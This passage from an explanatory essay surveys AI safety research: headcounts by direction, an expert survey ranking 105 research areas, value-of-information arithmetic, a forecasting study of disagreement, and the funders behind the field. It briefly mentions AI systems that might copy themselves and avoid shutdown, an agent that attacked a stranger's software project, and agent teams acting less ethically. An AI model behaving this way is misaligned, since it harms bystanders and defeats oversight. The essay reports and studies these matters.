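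The largest group, more than 500 people "in some sense", adjusts models' behaviour through training, mostly at AI companies. Another 100 to 200 try to reverse-engineer models' internal computation, and more than 100 build safeguards that run alongside a model, such as filters against misuse. An estimated 5 to 50 work on AI control, which aims to get useful work safely from a model that may be trying to cause harm. The review estimates that safety teams make up less than 5% of staff at each of five large AI companies.

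Some directions have very few researchers. The review estimates that 1 to 10 people work on "Scientist AI", a proposed system that would predict and explain without acting as an agent. Yoshua Bengio, who sits on the Singapore steering committee, is one of them. The proposal is similar to the non-agentic checks that Casper and Mindermann ask for. The review also estimates that 2 to 20 people study how weaker models can supervise stronger ones, and that 1 to 10 study how to supervise AI systems that improve other AI systems.

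These last figures look very low beside the demand for AI that oversees AI, although the review counts some of that work under other headings, including debate. Companies may also employ people to work on it without publishing anything. The figures date from 2025, before the UK AISI incident and METR's assessment of Anthropic, so they don't include anyone who may have joined the work because of either. They also omit people working on much of the Singapore agenda, because the review leaves out misuse, resilience and general tests of capability.

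## How research directions are ranked and funded

Counts of researchers show where people work now, but not where extra money would do the most good. Funders can ask specialists about that. In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) divided technical work on AI safety and security into 105 areas. They invited 515 researchers to rate the areas they knew, and only 53 did so. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, published the results in May 2025.

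### Scores for 105 areas

Respondents gave each area two scores, from 1 for "strongly disagree" to 5 for "strongly agree". For importance, they rated the claim that solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion of economic damage. For tractability, they rated the claim that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues then multiplied the two averages:

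promise = importance × tractability

The maximum is 25. The table shows the top five areas, with the number of people who gave each score in brackets.

| Area | Importance | Tractability | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| Tests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
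| Tests for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| Oversight and monitoring of agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
| Tests of hacking ability | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |

With so few raters, changing one score by a single point can change the order. If one of the four people who rated the deception tests had scored tractability one point lower, the average would have been 4.00 and the promise 4.75 × 4.00 = 19.00, moving the area from third to fifth. If the same person had also scored importance one point lower, the area would have been joint ninth. The leading area would have come third if one of its three importance raters had given it a 4 instead of a 5.

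The scores also don't reflect differences in scale. Solving one problem might prevent a few hundred deaths and solving another might prevent human extinction, but a respondent could reasonably give both a 5 because both are well above the threshold of 100 deaths.

Many respondents were probably rating their own field, though the survey was anonymous, so nobody can check. O'Brien and colleagues mainly invited people whose papers they had used as examples of each area, and asked respondents to choose areas that matched their expertise. All but one of the 53 respondents named at least one area as both important and tractable. O'Brien and colleagues call this a strong signal for funders, but researchers who believe in their own work and want more money for it would be expected to answer the same way.

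The ranking's broad pattern is more believable than its exact order. Nine of the top 15 areas involve evaluating, detecting or monitoring harm, and every area of research on interactions between AI agents ranked in the top 30. Respondents also agreed most about evaluation and monitoring, and disagreed most about how to build safety mechanisms.

### What a two-year limit hides

Theoretical work might take ten years to produce anything a developer could use. Someone who thought it was the best available use of $50 million could still disagree that $10 million would bring measurable progress in two years, and would then have to give it a low tractability score. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that their definitions put such work at a disadvantage. They chose these definitions to help funders who have to decide soon.

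Some interpretability research ranked lower because of its tractability scores. Understanding how language models reason internally got the maximum importance score of 5.00 but only 3.50 for tractability, and came twelfth. With a tractability score of 4.25, it would have tied for first place. Eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting a model to report what it knows even when people can't check, scored 4.25 for importance and 3.25 for tractability. Checking whether existing interpretability methods work came thirteenth, but it scored 4.00 for tractability, probably because researchers can make progress on it within two years.

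Traditional machine learning theory ranked near the bottom, partly because of the time limit but also because respondents thought it less directly useful against large-scale harm.

Security had the largest gap between importance and tractability. Controlling who can reach a model and through what interface scored 4.75 for importance and 2.75 for tractability. Protecting the supply chain of software and hardware scored 4.57 and 3.00. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that governments should fund this work, because it needs larger sums over longer periods than most other funders can commit.

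### When a finding is worth paying for

Neither score shows what anyone would do with the results of the research. Decision theorists judge a finding by the decisions it could change, and call the expected gain its value of information:

value of information = expected result of deciding with the finding − expected result of deciding without it

Suppose a company thinks there is a 10% chance that its new model is dangerous. Releasing a safe model gains 5, releasing a dangerous one loses 100, and withholding the model gives 0. Without further evidence, releasing the model has an expected value of 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 100 = −5.5, so the company should withhold it.

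Now suppose researchers develop a test that passes 90% of safe models and catches 80% of dangerous ones, and the company will release the model only if it passes. There is an 81% chance that the model is safe and passes, and a 2% chance that it is dangerous and passes. The expected value of the test is therefore 0.81 × 5 − 0.02 × 100 = 2.05. A perfect test would be worth 4.5, which is the most the company should pay for any evidence about this decision.

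If the test caught only half of the dangerous models, releasing the model whenever it passed would have an expected value of 4.05 − 5 = −0.95. The company would do better to withhold the model whatever the result, so the test would be worth nothing. A pass would lower the chance that the model is dangerous from 10% to about 6%, but release only makes sense below about 5%. To be worth anything here, the test has to catch at least about 60% of dangerous models.

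The value also depends on how worried the company was to begin with. The next table uses the original test, which catches 80%.

| Chance that the model is dangerous | Best choice without the test | Expected result without the test | Expected result with the test | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Release | 3.95 | 4.26 | 0.31 |
| 10% | Withhold | 0 | 2.05 | 2.05 |
| 50% | Withhold | 0 | 0 | 0 |

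Evidence is most useful when the decision is close. If the model has a 50% chance of being dangerous, a pass isn't reassuring enough to justify release. If the chance is 1%, the company would release the model by default, and the test only occasionally prevents that.

A company may also value a test much less than the public does. Suppose that most of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on other people, and the company would lose only 10. It would expect to gain 3.5 from releasing the model untested and 3.85 from testing it first, so it would pay at most 0.35 for the test. But for society as a whole, testing raises the expected value from −5.5 to 2.05, a gain of 7.55. This is a good reason for governments and charities to pay for tests that companies could afford themselves.

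Real decisions rarely have agreed probabilities and losses, so nobody can calculate the value of most safety research this way. The method also leaves out research that isn't meant to inform a decision. In the first example, a safeguard that cut the loss from 100 to 30 would make it worth releasing the model without a test, for an expected gain of 1.5. A ranking that favours evaluations may therefore undervalue work on making models safer. Researchers can still use the idea behind the calculation by asking, before they start a study, what result would make somebody act differently.

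### Which findings would change people's minds

Many decisions about AI depend on how dangerous people think it is, and people who have studied the subject disagree greatly. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute tried to find out what evidence would narrow the disagreement.

In April and May 2023, a study brought together 11 people who were very concerned about AI and 11 sceptics. The concerned participants were all experts on AI or its risks, while nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. They all estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. Over eight weeks of reading, discussion and video calls, the concerned group's median forecast fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%.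 Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably doesn't explain why the forecasts moved so little.

The participants also looked for "cruxes", questions that will be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their forecasts. For each one, they estimated how likely the answer was to be yes, and how likely they would then think a catastrophe was. Here are the median forecasts for five of them.

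| Event by 2030 | Concerned, if it happens | Concerned, if not | Sceptics, if it happens | Sceptics, if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 23% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Respected alignment researchers change their minds about the risk | 6% | 32% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Superforecasters change their minds about the risk | 28% | 17% | 1% | 0.02% |
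| Major powers go to war | 40% | 19% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| The government requires tests before release | 21% | 21% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The question about METR was among the best for bringing the two sides together, but Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would on average close only about 5% of the gap between a typical pair of opponents. One reason is that the median sceptic saw only a 1% chance of such a finding. Another is that someone with a very low forecast can't expect to raise it much. If a sceptic who now says 0.1% had more than a 10% chance of later saying over 1%, the average of their possible later forecasts would already be above 0.1%, so they should raise their forecast today. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* adds that when people disagree this much, probably no single question would resolve much of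 the disagreement.

The two groups mostly wanted different evidence. The concerned participants would respond most to news about alignment research, while the sceptics would respond most to new lethal technologies and demonstrations that AI systems seek power. Some much-discussed topics, such as whether AI would soon speed up economic growth, hardly mattered to either group. The forecasts predate METR's time horizons and the UK AISI incident, so the participants might choose different questions now.

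Rosenberg and colleagues also use the term "value of information", but they mean the expected change in a person's belief, whatever that person then does. One sceptic, for example, thought that governments should respond in the same way to a 1% chance of most people dying as to a 25% chance. Evidence that moved the sceptic's forecast from one to the other would be very informative in this sense but wouldn't change the policy the sceptic favoured.

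Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who expect AI to develop like other technologies, argue that governments should make reducing uncertainty a policy goal in its own right. The study partly supports them. Both groups expected to learn something from tests of dangerous capabilities, so people who agree on little else could agree to fund such tests. But the study also suggests that a government can't count on research to produce a consensus by 2030. Much of the benefit of research will have to come from improving narrower decisions, such as whether to release a particular model, that don't require people to agree about the year 2100.

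### Where the money comes from

Grantmakers rarely have calculations like those above to guide them, and they now have a great deal of money to allocate. The largest is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, whose main donors are Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. According to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (attracting and training people for the work) in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It is on track to commit over $1 billion in 2026, including $352 million committed in August alone.

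Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant is $160 million for Resolution, the organisation that Irving leads. It has also recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI. Epoch AI's forecasts of AI capabilities fall in the survey's top-ranked area, and Redwood's work on controlling untrusted models falls in the area ranked fifteenth. The grant to Resolution fits the ranking less well, because part of Resolution's work is in singular learning theory, which has a lot in common with some of the mathematical topics near the bottom. But the survey asked what $10 million could do in two years, and this grant is 16 times as large. Resolution says in *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* that it expects to need more later.

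Coefficient Giving has also sped up its decisions. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Coefficient took 12 days from the first conversation to approve $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman to set up an institute that encourages leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. It says it is moving faster because transformative AI may arrive within a few years, and because it expects a wave of new donors, whose money will do more good if strong organisations already exist to receive it.

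Staff time is now the main limit on Coefficient's grants. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, written from inside the organisation, explains that for each grantmaker it doesn't hire, millions of dollars usually go unspent for another year. Besides choosing among applications, grantmakers reshape proposals, renew and expand grants to organisations that have done well, and look for important gaps that a new organisation could fill. Their judgement about what is missing therefore affects which research exists, much as a list of gaps in a safety case can.

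The *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026) gives rough figures for other donors. Many are estimates, and some of the money may be counted twice because funders give to one another.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |
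| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million |

On these figures, Coefficient will provide more than half of this year's philanthropic money. A large funder can back projects that nobody else could afford, but its errors of judgement will affect much of the field. The OpenAI Foundation is a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, so researchers whose findings might hurt the company could reasonably hesitate to depend on the foundation's money.

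Public funding is smaller. The UK's AI Security Institute started the Alignment Project in July 2025 with over £15 million, and contributions from other governments, companies and charities then increased the total. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* puts OpenAI's share at £5.6 million. The institute's *The Alignment Project* reports that the first round gave over £27 million to more than 60 projects, in grants of £50,000 to £1 million. Researchers could also get computing power and advice from the institute's staff.

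GovCon Exec (2026) reported in February that a second round would probably open in the summer, but a similar programme is now unlikely this year, according to the project's website. Some of the people who ran the project are now at Resolution, whose grant from Coefficient is more than four times the total the project gave its 60 recipients. Many small grants let a funder explore ideas and find new people, while one large grant lets a team buy computing power and hire for several years. There is a good case for doing both, because there is so little evidence about which approach to alignment will work.

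None of these totals includes what AI companies spend on their own safety teams. Company researchers don't have to apply for grants, and they can study models before release, but they work for an employer with products to sell. OpenAI says it funds independent work partly because no single organisation can ensure that advanced AI is safe.

### Research that also makes AI more capable

Some people doubt that this spending makes the world safer, partly because safety research can also help developers build more powerful systems. One of O'Brien and colleagues' respondents had this worry about the top-ranked area. A good method for predicting which abilities will emerge in larger models could help companies prepare for dangerous ones, but also help them decide what to build next. The respondent suggested directing the money to academics and independent researchers and giving them access to the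 most advanced models. That might change what they choose to study, but companies could still use any method they published.

A project can be worthwhile even if it advances capabilities. If it brings a safeguard forward by six months and the dangerous ability it guards against by two, people gain four months of protection, but they lose four if the figures are reversed. Nobody can measure these effects well. Developers learn little about building a stronger agent from investigating why an agent attacked a stranger's software project. But automated safety research is much harder to judge, because an AI system that can do good alignment research can probably also do good capabilities research.

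### The pull of easily published problems

Researchers build careers on publications, so they have a reason to choose problems that produce clear results quickly. O'Brien and colleagues worry that funders and newcomers will follow the most visible laboratories and the prevailing methods, and neglect less publicised work that might matter more. They intended their survey to help correct this.

But the survey may have the same bias. O'Brien and colleagues found most of their experts through published papers and let them choose what to rate. Sixteen rated research on detecting hidden capabilities, while 29 of the 105 areas got too few ratings to appear in the ranking. A neglected problem is likely to have few specialists to advocate for it. Funders can compensate by looking for gaps themselves and giving researchers enough time to work on problems that may not produce a paper for years.

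Michael Dickens, who reviewed the field for the research group Rethink Priorities, thinks the bias goes further and favours research of every kind over putting its results into practice. He estimates that work on getting governments and companies to adopt safety measures receives less than 10% as much money as research. He also cites an estimate, based on LinkedIn profiles, that AI governance has three times as many researchers as advocates. These numbers are rough, but the argument is sound up to a point, since a safety test is useless if no one acts on the result.

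### Waiting for evidence

A call for more research can be a way to put off a decision. Dickens writes that it would be ideal to spend 10 to 20 years building a field of AI policy and reaching a consensus before campaigning, but that this would probably be too late.

Whether waiting is cautious depends on what happens in the meantime. The company in the earlier example withheld its new model until it had evidence, so more research delayed the release. If companies can release models until somebody proves they are dangerous, more research delays the precautions instead. Suppose a precaution costs 1 a year and removes a 2% annual chance of losing 100. Waiting three years for a study then costs 3 more, on average, than acting now. A government could avoid this extra cost by imposing the precaution at once and lifting it if the study shows it is unnecessary.

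This reply works only for precautions that a government can easily reverse. It's also much less convincing for very expensive precautions, such as the moratorium on advanced AI development that Dickens favours, because the more a precaution costs, the more it is worth knowing whether it's necessary.

### Whether alignment is the right goal

The most sweeping objection is that much of this research has the wrong aim. Großmann (2026) argues in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* that alignment has no clear definition, that nobody can guarantee it in a complex system, and that it wouldn't be enough to keep society safe.

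The definition is hard to apply because people's values conflict and change, and AI itself may change them. People also can't judge alignment by its results. Großmann imagines an AI system that invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2000. It would have seemed aligned by the standards of the time, but if transformers later caused great harm, someone could call it misaligned in retrospect. This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to give AI the right values once and for all, but it matters less for most of the experiments that funders now support. Researchers don't need a theory of human values to recognise clear misbehaviour, such as Mythos 5's attack on a stranger's software project.

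Großmann's argument about guarantees draws on results from computer science, such as the result that, for sufficiently general systems, no program can decide in every case whether an action will cause harm. But these results are about the worst case. Engineers prove important properties of particular programs even though no method can check every possible program. Großmann accepts that developers can meet narrow goals under restricted conditions, but replies that even rare failures add up. With 100 million uses a day, a failure rate of one in a million means 100 failures a day. Developers therefore also need ways to contain and repair the damage, but reducing the rate from one in a thousand to one in a million would still prevent 99.9% of the failures.

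The argument that alignment isn't sufficient is the most persuasive. Großmann describes a small group of hackers who would give up on an unfamiliar target without help. An AI system might explain how the target works, interpret its logs and adapt existing code. Each of these would be acceptable help by itself, but together they might make the attack possible. Agents that behave well individually can also behave badly as a group. In one experiment Großmann cites, teams of models trained to follow Anthropic's written principles for Claude achieved business goals better than single models did, but acted less ethically. Großmann concedes that none of the cited studies shows that the individual agents were perfectly aligned to begin with.

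Few of the people who plan this research claim that alignment is sufficient. The Google DeepMind and Singapore agendas both recognise that society needs other protections too, and the experts in the survey rated research on interactions between agents highly. Großmann also regards alignment as an important way to reduce risk, so the practical disagreement is about priorities. Großmann wants people to invest now in limiting harm and making institutions more resilient, rather than wait for a solution to alignment that may never come. Funders can do this without abandoning alignment research, but while Coefficient is short of grantmakers, spending more of their time on one kind of project leaves less for the other.
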